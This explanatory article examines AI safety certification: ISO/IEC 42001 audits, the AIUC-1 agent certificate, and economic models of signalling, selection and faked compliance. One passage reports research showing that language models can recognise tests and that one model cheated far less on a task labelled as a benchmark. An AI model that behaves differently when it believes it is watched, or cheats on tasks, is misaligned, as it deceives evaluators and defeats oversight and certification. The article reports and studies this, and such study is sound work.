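# Safety certification for AI projects: condition of funding, marketing signal, and effect on developers

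## What is a safety certificate, and what can it certify about AI?

A safety certificate is a written statement, by a body other than the developer, that a product, an organisation or a person met stated requirements at a given time. Buyers in food, health care and computer security have long used certificates to judge things they cannot inspect. Certification bodies now also issue them to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and funders, governments, insurers and customers can make financial decisions depend on whether a developer has one.

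Buyers learn very different things from different kinds of certificate. In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkspur trains a language model, a program that answers text with text, and sells it to medical clinics as an assistant. The assistant sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine and drafts a reply to each.

### From standard to label

Certification starts with a standard, which is a published list of requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the best-known standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with a certificate. Larkspur would choose a certification body, whose auditors would read Larkspur's records, interview its staff and, if the standard requires it, test the assistant. If Larkspur meets the requirements, the body issues the certificate, and Larkspur can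 then show a label, or seal, on its website.

Most buyers see only the label, which contains the least information. The certificate behind it covers only a defined scope. Larkspur's might cover the office that maintains the clinic product but not the team that trains the model, and a clinic would have to read the certificate to find out.

Certification bodies can themselves be accredited, which means that a national accreditation body officially recognizes them as competent. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and ISO, names ISO/IEC 17021 as the standard for certification bodies and ISO/IEC 17011 as the standard for the bodies that accredit them. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, an international association of national accreditors, has since taken over the IAF's work. A certification body can operate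 without accreditation, and ISO cautions that the lack of it does not prove a body disreputable.

For the most advanced AI, accrediting and supervising auditors is still largely a plan. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, called for a programme to accredit auditors of the leading developers and a separate body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

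### Who does the checking

Larkspur could instead declare its assistant safe itself, which is called first-party assessment. A large hospital group might send its own engineers to test the assistant before signing a contract, which is second-party assessment. Certification is third-party assessment, done by an assessor that neither makes nor buys the product.

Larkspur's own staff know the assistant best, but they also have the most to gain from praising it. The hospital group has good reason to be strict, but it tests for its own needs and may keep the results to itself, and a village clinic could not afford to run such tests. The certification body can serve all the clinics at once, but its weakness is limited access. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest and still see too little to judge the risk.

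They therefore sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The lowest level matches the best current practice in AI, and the top two are not yet feasible. So an honest certificate for Larkspur would rely partly on what Larkspur told the auditor, and a buyer should want to know how much.

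### People, organisations and products

According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, an assessor can examine a product, service, process, claim, system or person. Three kinds of certificate matter most for AI.

Larkspur's head of safety might hold a personal certificate, earned by passing an exam. A clinic would learn from it that she knows her subject, but not whether Larkspur's managers listen to her. She would also take the certificate with her if she resigned.

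A management-system certificate covers the organisation. It attests that Larkspur has the procedures a standard requires, not that its product is safe. ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, is the model for this kind of certificate. IAF and ISO expect a certified organisation to supply conforming products consistently, but they say that certification does not guarantee that every product will conform and does not certify any product. For the food-safety standard, IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns that a certified producer may still have to recall food. ISO/IEC 42001, the counterpart for AI, is also a management-system standard.

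A product certificate attests that a particular product passed stated tests. Larkspur's might record that version 3.1 of the assistant flagged at least 99% of the urgent messages in a test set. That is much closer to what a clinic wants to know, though it holds only for version 3.1 and messages like those in the set.

The last two kinds usually differ in whether they set requirements for procedures or for results. A procedural rule might oblige Larkspur to test each release for missed emergencies, record the outcome and have a named manager sign it. Larkspur could follow all these steps and still satisfy the rule with an assistant that misses one emergency in five. In the worst case, which researchers call symbolic adoption, the records exist only for the auditor and daily practice doesn't change. However, a standard for organisations could also set a maximum rate of incidents, and a standard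 for products could require only documents.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that certificates should be based on results. They compare AI with cars, which buyers trust not only because the factory followed good practice, but also because the car passed tests and someone tracks incidents once the model is on the road. They advocate certification, but their point is sound, though limited.

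A product test cannot reveal some dangers. A thief could steal Larkspur's model, or Larkspur could internally use a riskier version that customers never see. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company for reasons like these. A procedural certificate, though, is only as good as the procedures it covers, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds limited evidence on how well AI developers' risk management works in practice. An auditor can confirm that Larkspur follows the recommended practices without anyone knowing how much those practices reduce risk.

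### Why AI is hard to certify

Larkspur will change its model many times a year, and each change could invalidate its certificate. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to every finding and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Aviation has a somewhat similar rule. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools used in building aircraft systems, a relevant change voids the approval unless the applicant shows that it still holds, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The same paper finds that AI governance documents by default have no expiry. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from RTAU, a British government unit on responsible technology, uses cybersecurity to show that a more detailed certificate tends to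 stay valid for less time.

Regulators have begun to accept changes that a developer declares in advance. The European Union's AI Act spares such changes a fresh assessment if the first assessment covered them, and the American regulator of medical devices accepts plans for future modifications. Both rules presuppose that an update changes what the developer declared and little else. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested that assumption on language models. In their method the developer first commits to a region of inputs, E, where behaviour may change, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the definition so that nobody can redraw it later. After training, they measure leakage:

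λ(E) = P(the new model decides differently from the old | the input lies outside E)

A cap on total change could not replace this, because a useful update is supposed to change something. In one of the cases studied, the declared region held 8.9% of inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Changes within the region therefore made up 2.1% of all decisions, before counting any leakage outside it.

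The main test used multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. When updates were meant to specialise a model in one domain or give it a new policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions they changed fell inside the declared region. Changes outside the region can fail to show up in average scores at all. One medical update raised accuracy outside its region by 1.1 percentage points while changing 9.9% of the decisions there.

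Usama and Qadir partly solved this by training the new model to stick to the old one's decisions on a sample of ordinary inputs. They could then certify leakage below 5% using a few hundred to a few thousand examples. This would help with the half of Larkspur's product that sorts messages into urgent and routine, but not the half that drafts replies. In open-ended chat, processing the same inputs in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of the unchanged model's responses, and they could not certify any update.

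Larkspur could sell the same model to a bank or a school. Even among clinics the risk differs, since a missed emergency is less dangerous where a nurse rereads every message than where nobody looks until morning. Bengio and colleagues conclude that use across so many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. RAND Europe, in a study prepared for Microsoft, found the same problem with ethical and legal criteria, which vary with the field of use and the local culture. A product certificate that names the settings it covers will leave out many buyers, while one that is vague about them will mean little to any buyer.

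**Models that recognise tests.** A crash test works because the car behaves the same way in the laboratory as on the road. A language model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a collection of 746, some from safety tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

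That study measured an ability, not whether models act on it. The evidence on whether they do is thinner and more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

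In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and its author calls it tentative. If the pattern is general, though, a certifier who runs an obvious test would record a cheating rate about a fifth of the true one. The error could also run the other way, since, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly in a test because it has detected that nothing real is at stake.

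Procedural certificates only partly avoid the risk that a model will distort the evidence. A model cannot distort an auditor's interview with Larkspur's staff, but much of what the staff would describe is how they tested the model, and the model could have distorted those tests.

### A condition of money, or a marketing signal

A certificate can bring Larkspur income in two ways. First, a funder or buyer can require it. A foundation might release a grant, or a health ministry accept a bid, only if Larkspur holds the certificate. IAF and ISO mention the right to tender for contracts as a common use of ISO 9001. The funder or buyer chooses the standard, and Larkspur has no reason to do more than pass.

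In the second case, Larkspur voluntarily gets a certificate and advertises it, hoping clinics will choose Larkspur over a rival. Larkspur chooses the standard, and the clinics have to notice the label, understand it and care about it for it to influence their choice. RTAU reports that some sustainability labels failed because users did not recognise them. Whether the label is informative also depends on how much harder it is for a careless firm to obtain than for a careful one, which is the central question in the economics of signalling.

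A voluntary certificate can become a requirement in practice. SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data, began as voluntary, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues recount that large corporate buyers demanded it from suppliers until it was effectively mandatory, without any law. Licensing goes further, because a firm without a licence may not sell at all. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, the American government's telecommunications and information agency, judged it impractical to require certification of every AI system and recorded the worry that licensing would favour established companies over new ones.

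### Selection effect and treatment effect

Suppose a town offers a voluntary weekend course in careful driving, with a certificate at the end. Over the next year, the drivers who took it have 3 accidents per 100 people, and the drivers who skipped it have 6. The drivers who enrolled were probably more careful to begin with. If they would have had 4 accidents per 100 without the course, then of the 3-accident difference, 2 come from who enrolled, which is the selection effect, and 1 comes from what the course did to them, which is the treatment effect.

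Now suppose insurers give certified drivers a discount. Drivers with bad records pay the highest premiums, so they have the most to gain and are the ones who mostly sign up. The course cuts their accidents from 8 per 100 drivers to 7, but everyone else has only 6. Economists call it adverse selection when the less trustworthy are more likely to apply. Certified drivers are now the more dangerous group, even though the course helped them as much as it helped the others.

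The same is true of AI developers. RTAU notes that some firms seek certificates because of their values or to set their brand apart, and Larkspur may be one of them. If Larkspur was already careful, the certificate doesn't change how it works. The certificate still helps a clinic choosing between Larkspur and an uncertified rival, because the clinic only needs to know which supplier is safer. But a foundation that requires certificates in order to make developers safer needs certification to have a treatment effect. To measure that effect, the foundation would have to estimate what Larkspur would have done without the certificate, which nobody can observe.

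## When would a certificate change what a developer does?

Whether certification changes what a developer does depends on how much it costs the developer and how much it earns them. Economists have studied such incentives since the 1970s. They first asked why sellers of good products may earn nothing extra for them, and then when a signal such as a diploma could fix that.

### Why care can go unrewarded

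Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. In his example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, x, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, so a buyer values them at only 0.75p on average. This is less than the price, whatever p is, so no car sells.

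The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains that year's Nobel prize in economics, has a milder version with only two qualities that is closer to the case of AI. Suppose clinics would pay $200,000 for a medical assistant from a careful developer and $100,000 for one from a careless developer, but can't tell which is which. If half of the developers are careful, clinics will pay at most $150,000 for either. If careful developers need $160,000 to cover their costs, they must leave the market or take less care. Clinics will then pay only $100,000, because only careless developers remain.

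Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI is already such a market, because a firm that pays for safety teams and outside testing can't charge more for them. Publishing the results doesn't help much, because a firm that documents its product's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, a risk its rivals can avoid by keeping quiet. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. The survey is small, but investors who can't tell how careful a company is will struggle to reward it for being careful.

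Akerlof counted certification among the remedies, along with guarantees and brand names. If a certificate let clinics recognise the careful developer, it could be worth up to $100,000, the gap between the two prices. The certificate might also have a treatment effect, since the careful developer could now afford to stay careful. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because the developer's practices would not change.

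### What makes a certificate informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers who can't observe a worker's productivity might infer it from education. He deliberately assumed that education doesn't make anyone more productive. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education, counting effort as well as money, costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

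A less productive worker then stays away if 2 − y* < 1, and a more productive one enrols if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < y* < 2

Within that range, the diploma sorts workers perfectly. If education took the same money and effort for everyone, all workers would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from the diploma.

A certificate separates careful from careless developers only if it is worth its cost to the careful ones and not to the careless ones. If careless developers find it cheap and especially useful, certified developers can even be less careful than uncertified ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives a web privacy seal as an example of this adverse selection.

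A stricter requirement isn't necessarily better. In Spence's example, an education threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 and only makes the productive ones get more education. A requirement can also persist without sorting anyone. If employers assume that workers without a diploma are unproductive, everyone may find it worth getting one, and the employers never see any evidence against their assumption. Likewise, a funder could require a certificate that every applicant holds and learn nothing from it about any of them.

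### When the careless lab improves

Suppose a certificate is worth $100,000 to any lab that holds it. Complying costs a careful lab $30,000, mostly for an audit and for documenting what it already does. It costs a careless lab $80,000, because that lab has to hire testers and fix the problems they find. The careful lab gains $70,000 by certifying and the careless lab gains $20,000, so both certify, and the careless lab improves.

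If the certificate is worth only 60, the careful lab still gains 30 by getting it. The careless lab would lose 20, so it doesn't seek certification, and neither lab changes its conduct.

When the certificate is worth 60, it perfectly distinguishes careful labs from careless ones but has no treatment effect, so a researcher who compared certified with uncertified labs would find a large difference in safety that certification had not caused. At 100 it has a treatment effect but no longer reveals which labs were careful to begin with. Spence similarly argued that if education raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone gets it and it may stop being a signal. A funder looking for careful labs would therefore want a value between 30 and 80, while a funder trying to reform careless ones would need a value above 80.

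### When faking is cheaper than reform

So far the careless lab has had to reform to get the certificate. Suppose it can instead fake its paperwork for 20. With probability p someone catches it, and it loses 100 in fines and lost business, though it keeps what the certificate has already earned. If the certificate is worth V, the lab gets

- V − 80 by reforming
- V − 20 − 100p by faking

V appears in both lines and cancels out. Faking beats reform whenever p is below 0.6, whatever the certificate is worth. With an even chance of being caught, the careless lab's options look like this:

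| Value of certificate | Gain from reforming | Gain from faking | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −20 | −10 | Stays out |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | Fakes |
| 200 | 120 | 130 | Fakes |

When faking was impossible, raising the certificate's value from 60 to 100 led the careless lab to reform. Here faking is possible, so a larger grant draws more applicants, but a careless lab can get the certificate without reforming.

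The penalty has to grow with the grant. If a lab that gets caught must also repay the full value of the certificate, faking is profitable only when p is below 60/(V + 100). That threshold is 0.3 for a certificate worth 100 and 0.2 for one worth 200, so a larger grant now discourages faking. This assumes that the funder keeps checking after it pays and can recover the money, which may be difficult if a start-up has spent it.

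A certifier could also make faking more expensive. If a convincing fake cost 50 instead of 20, faking would be worthwhile only when p is below 0.3. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes random spot-audits of researchers' work, among other measures, to raise the expected cost of hollow compliance, but it concedes that well-resourced actors may still produce convincing hollow evidence. The certifier must also want to catch fakes, which is less certain if the labs are its paying customers.

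Symbolic adoption, in which a developer keeps records only for the auditor, works as well as forgery for faking compliance. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applied management research on certificates to AI and identified this as a particular concern. Symbolic adoption depends on false positives, where a certifier passes an applicant that doesn't meet the criteria. Certifiers can also produce false negatives by rejecting applicants that do meet them.

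AI certifiers can easily approve a system or developer that doesn't meet the standard. Some properties of a system, such as bias, show up only over many observations, which an organised assessor can collect. Outsiders can't detect others at all, such as whether a developer tested its system rigorously before release. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes". Without inside information, an assessor has almost no chance of catching a lie about testing.

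Most of their remedies would change a number in the example. Repeated assessment by independent experts who gather their own evidence would raise p. Heavy losses of reputation or sales after a failure would raise the penalty. They also want to keep the burden light so that labs that meet the criteria don't stay away, but that is hard to combine with thorough inspection. If a stricter audit raised the careful lab's cost from 30 to 65, a certificate worth 60 would attract no honest applicants.

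The example also treats a lab as a single calculating agent. But as Cihon and colleagues point out, an organisation may take some parts of a standard seriously and adopt others for show, sometimes because its people disagree about whether the standard matters. They are still fairly optimistic, citing research in which firms with environmental certificates had more of the required practices, and firms with those practices performed better. However, a selection effect alone could produce these correlations.

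### A grant condition and a label

A condition of funding is all or nothing, so it gives Larkspur no reason to do more than pass, even if its assistant already does better. If the funder allows the assistant to miss 2% of urgent messages and it now misses 1%, Larkspur could let the rate rise to 2% and still keep the grant.

A safety requirement for one firm can let its supplier do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer whose technology a specialist adapts for a particular use. When the regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, the general-purpose developer can invest very little in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. A funder might cause the same problem by requiring certificates from firms that adapt Larkspur's model but not from Larkspur.

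A label used for marketing earns a lab only what buyers will pay for it. Suppose it would be worth 100 if every clinic noticed it and cared. If only 60% of clinics do, it is worth 60, and the careless lab doesn't seek certification. That lab would profit from reforming only if more than 80% of clinics noticed and cared. If fewer than 30% did, even the careful lab wouldn't seek certification.

A label can also fail because nobody expects it to mean anything. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, employers who believe education carries no information about workers pay nothing extra for it, so workers don't acquire it and employers never see evidence against their belief. A new AI label could fail in the same way, even if it would have worked once buyers trusted it. A funder can avoid this by promising in advance to fund projects that earn the label.

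On the other hand, buyers can withdraw their trust. If clinics learn that half of the certified labs are fakes, they will pay $150,000 for a certified assistant instead of $200,000, and the certificate's value falls from $100,000 to $50,000. This hurts the honest labs as well as the fakes, but it makes faking less profitable. A grant, by contrast, stays the same size until the funder notices the fakes and acts.

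### One pass mark or several

With a single pass mark, the careful lab in the example has no reason to improve. A higher tier worth another 50 would give it a reason if the extra work cost less than 50. A lower tier could bring in the careless lab. Suppose the main certificate is worth 60, and a basic one is worth 40 and costs the careful lab 15 and the careless lab 30. The careless lab then gains 10 by making the improvements the basic certificate requires. The careful lab still chooses the main certificate, because it gains 30 from that and only 25 from the basic one. But if buyers valued the basic certificate at 50, the careful lab would choose it too, and buyers could no longer tell the two labs apart by their certificates.

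The best evidence on tiers comes from LEED, an American certificate for green buildings with four levels. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined the scores of 5,238 buildings. Gold required 39 points, and 523 buildings scored exactly 39, compared with 48 that scored 38. There were similar jumps at the Silver and Platinum cut-offs but none at 43 points, an arbitrary score the researchers tested as a check. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cut-offs, compared the actual scores with it, and estimated that almost 19% of buildings scored higher than they would have without the tiers.

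That looks like a treatment effect, though perhaps a smaller one than 19% suggests. We can't tell from the counts whether an owner pushed a building up from 37 points to 39 or would have reached 43 but stopped at Gold. Some points also cost much more than others. According to Rysman, Simcoe and Wang, in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, builders can earn them by installing bicycle racks or by cleaning up contaminated land. An owner who is one point short will presumably try cheap options like bicycle racks first.

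Rysman and colleagues also used LEED data to simulate a certificate with two levels instead of four. Some builders at the lower levels aimed higher, but total investment fell because builders typically earn only the minimum points for their level. The best design started the upper level at Gold. Starting it at Platinum was too demanding to influence many builders, and starting it at Silver let many who would have gone for Gold do less. The right cut-off for AI developers would depend on their costs, which nobody has measured in this way.

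Many labels just say "certified", even though finer grades can encourage more effort. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory ones gave fine or exact grades. They argue that this is because a mediocre firm won't volunteer for a test that publishes its mediocrity. In one version of their model, firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. With a pass mark at 0.5, the whole top half applies, and the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality falls by about half. The model takes quality as fixed, so it predicts which firms apply but not whether they improve. It also suggests that a funder who can insist on certification has less reason to withhold exact scores.

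Lower tiers can acquire a stigma. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, describe sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier and, if it rejects them, move down to an easier one. Certifiers rarely publish rejections, so buyers suspect that any seller with a lower-tier certificate has failed elsewhere. This leads more sellers to try the demanding certifier first, which makes the suspicion more accurate. If stigma cut the value of the basic certificate in the example from 40 to 25, the careless lab would drop out again.

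### Meeting the wrong criteria

A lab could honestly meet every requirement and be no safer, because the requirements were wrong. Cihon and colleagues call this "means-ends decoupling", and better auditing would not fix it. For example, a standard might require a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well, which would keep developers from switching when a better one appears. Another might raise performance in a way that uses more computing power, causing environmental harm that the standard doesn't measure. Rigid rules can also stop developers from finding better solutions of their own.

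Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals, most of which had yet to start. They rated outside certification of organisations highly for accuracy, but gave no type of certificate more than a medium rating for serving its purpose. These ratings were the researchers' own judgements, not measurements of results. They recommend relying less on rigid rules and more on changing a developer's internal culture. But an auditor can check a test log more easily than a culture, so a standard that leaves more to judgement may be easier to satisfy on paper.

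## Which certificates can AI developers get, and what does each check?

The most established AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so auditors examine how a developer runs its AI work. Most newer certificates are for individual products, and one of them, AIUC-1, requires simulated attacks on the product.

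### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of a 51-page document that ISO/IEC (2023) sell. Larkspur would start with clause 4 by identifying who has a stake in its AI, such as clinics and patients, and what they need. It would then choose the scope of its management system, meaning the offices, teams and products that the rules apply to.

Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, which is mostly about risk. Clause 7 covers support, such as trained staff and proper records, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Larkspur must then check its performance, partly through internal audits (clause 9), and correct any problems it finds (clause 10). The cycle repeats for as long as Larkspur wants to keep the certificate. ISO 9001 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 have the same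 structure, so a company certified to either will already be familiar with the process.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes two assessments that the standard requires. Every developer needs a risk assessment. Larkspur's might include the danger that a new version of its model misses more emergencies than the old one. A developer also needs an impact assessment if its system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. Larkspur would have to consider what happens to a patient whose emergency the assistant misses, and whether the assistant misses emergencies more often when patients write poor English.

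Neither assessment has a pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on missed emergencies, and Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and the law.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are safeguards such as a documented procedure for testing a system before release. They fall under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. Larkspur has to compare its own safeguards with the list and justify leaving out any of the controls. Other annexes give guidance on the controls and list risks such as model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable as the messages it receives change.

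### How the audit works

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, which usually takes a day or two, the auditors read Larkspur's documents, meet the people who run the management system and raise any concerns. They typically return four to twelve weeks later to see whether the procedures work in practice. If more than six months pass, Larkspur may have to repeat the first stage.

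*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. The auditor records each requirement a developer fails to meet as a minor or major nonconformity. Under the paper's own rules, a failure becomes more serious if it affects the whole management system or could endanger people.

The certificate typically lasts three years, and auditors return every year for a surveillance audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, requires the body to suspend the certificate if Larkspur refuses these audits or persistently fails to meet the requirements. If Larkspur then doesn't fix the problem, the body must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope.

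A developer can pass nearly every audit question with rather weak practices. Surve and colleagues invented a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and made up the audit evidence for it. They judged whether each practice met the standard and how mature it was, for example whether staff applied it consistently, monitored it and improved it. The company met the standard on 89.9% of the questions, but only 34.3% of those passes reached the researchers' category of high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% when they defined the category differently. These figures illustrate the gap between passing and doing well, but they aren't estimates for real companies.

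An audit may also be of little help in finding a technical fault. Surve and colleagues examined an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. It had lost track of the pedestrian's position, its software chose an unsafe manoeuvre, and remote staff couldn't intervene in time. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could record poor risk management at such a company without identifying which of these problems needed fixing.

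### Who checks the auditors

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue the certificate. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, from the British Standards Institution (BSI), explains that the standard specifies the expertise needed for each role in a certification body because the market is so new. BSI released the British edition in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. Bodies that issued certificates in the meantime had only general rules to follow, none specific to AI.

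The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's national accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification to BSI. BSI (2025) announced this in November 2025, though the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) dates it to January 2026. According to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability and management systems during and after a pilot programme. During the pilot, UKAS staff watched auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to finishing the pilot, and another 12 were applying.

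BSI was first only in the UKAS scheme. It already had Dutch accreditation and added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). In an announcement carried by Automate, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI gains business if buyers take that warning seriously, but they can easily act on it by checking who accredited the certification body.

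### Which developers hold it

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. It reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft had only parts of their AI operations certified. AWS and Google Cloud are only the cloud-computing businesses of Amazon and Google. Google's most advanced models come from a different division, Google DeepMind, so a customer can't assume that Google Cloud's certificate covers the people who train them.

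So many leading developers are certified that the certificate does little to help a customer choose among them. It may distinguish them from smaller firms, but partly because larger firms can more easily afford it. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, especially if they must also meet European standards. A small developer without the certificate may therefore be just as careful as a large one that has it.

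### Why it doesn't show compliance with the EU AI Act

Suppose Larkspur adapts its model to help a bank decide who gets a loan. The European Union's AI Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Larkspur can't avoid the Act's requirements by concluding in its own risk assessment that the product is harmless. The requirements apply to this particular system and include good training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Larkspur would have to show that the system meets them before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

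An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have examined Larkspur's procedures within the scope Larkspur chose, which might not include the bank's product. The Act also assigns different duties to companies that provide, import, distribute or use a system. Dhiman therefore warns against tables that match clauses of the standard with articles of the Act as if one could replace the other. But he thinks a developer can use much of the same evidence for both, such as test records and its risk register.

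Under European law, if a company follows a European standard that the European Commission has formally recognised, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company this presumption. According to CEPA, the European standards bodies published the first standard written for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers quality management at providers of high-risk systems, and will give those that follow it this presumption once the Commission recognises it.

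A deal in May 2026 postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

Some certification bodies are preparing to assess systems under the EU AI Act. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes this service for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. BSI's assessors examine the system's technical documentation, the provider's quality management and the supporting evidence.

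Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### AIUC-1 for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. If Larkspur let its assistant book appointments and order repeat prescriptions, a mistake could do harm before anyone checked it. The certificate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

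The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The developer would provide evidence that it had restricted which tools the agent can use, limited its transactions and kept records of the agent's actions. It might also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job.

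An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might check that Larkspur had a procedure for setting such limits, while an AIUC-1 tester would try to get past them. AIUC adds that testing only the underlying model isn't enough. The same model could be safe in an assistant that only drafts replies and dangerous in one that can order drugs.

*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm accredited for AIUC-1. After the developer chooses which agents to certify, AIUC looks for gaps in its safeguards and helps it close them. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as false statements, data leaks and prompt injection, in which outside text causes an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the same division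 of work, with BSI auditing only policies, processes and other operational controls.

AIUC helps developers close gaps before the test, which is a plausible way for its certificate to have a treatment effect. The size of the effect would depend on how many of those gaps developers would have closed anyway. This help also means that AIUC tests safeguards it helped to build.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, the developer must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent. That is much more often than an ISO surveillance audit. Even so, AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions should reassess a system after any material change, such as a new model version, new instructions or a new tool. Buyers would need to know whether there had been any such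 change since the last test.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but sees several weaknesses. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to certify and with which tools and data. A vendor can meet some controls on safety and effects on society with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents.

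Buyers can find some certified companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June the Alliance began letting listed companies display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance contributed to the AIUC-1 standard, so it is not a disinterested judge of it.

### Other labels

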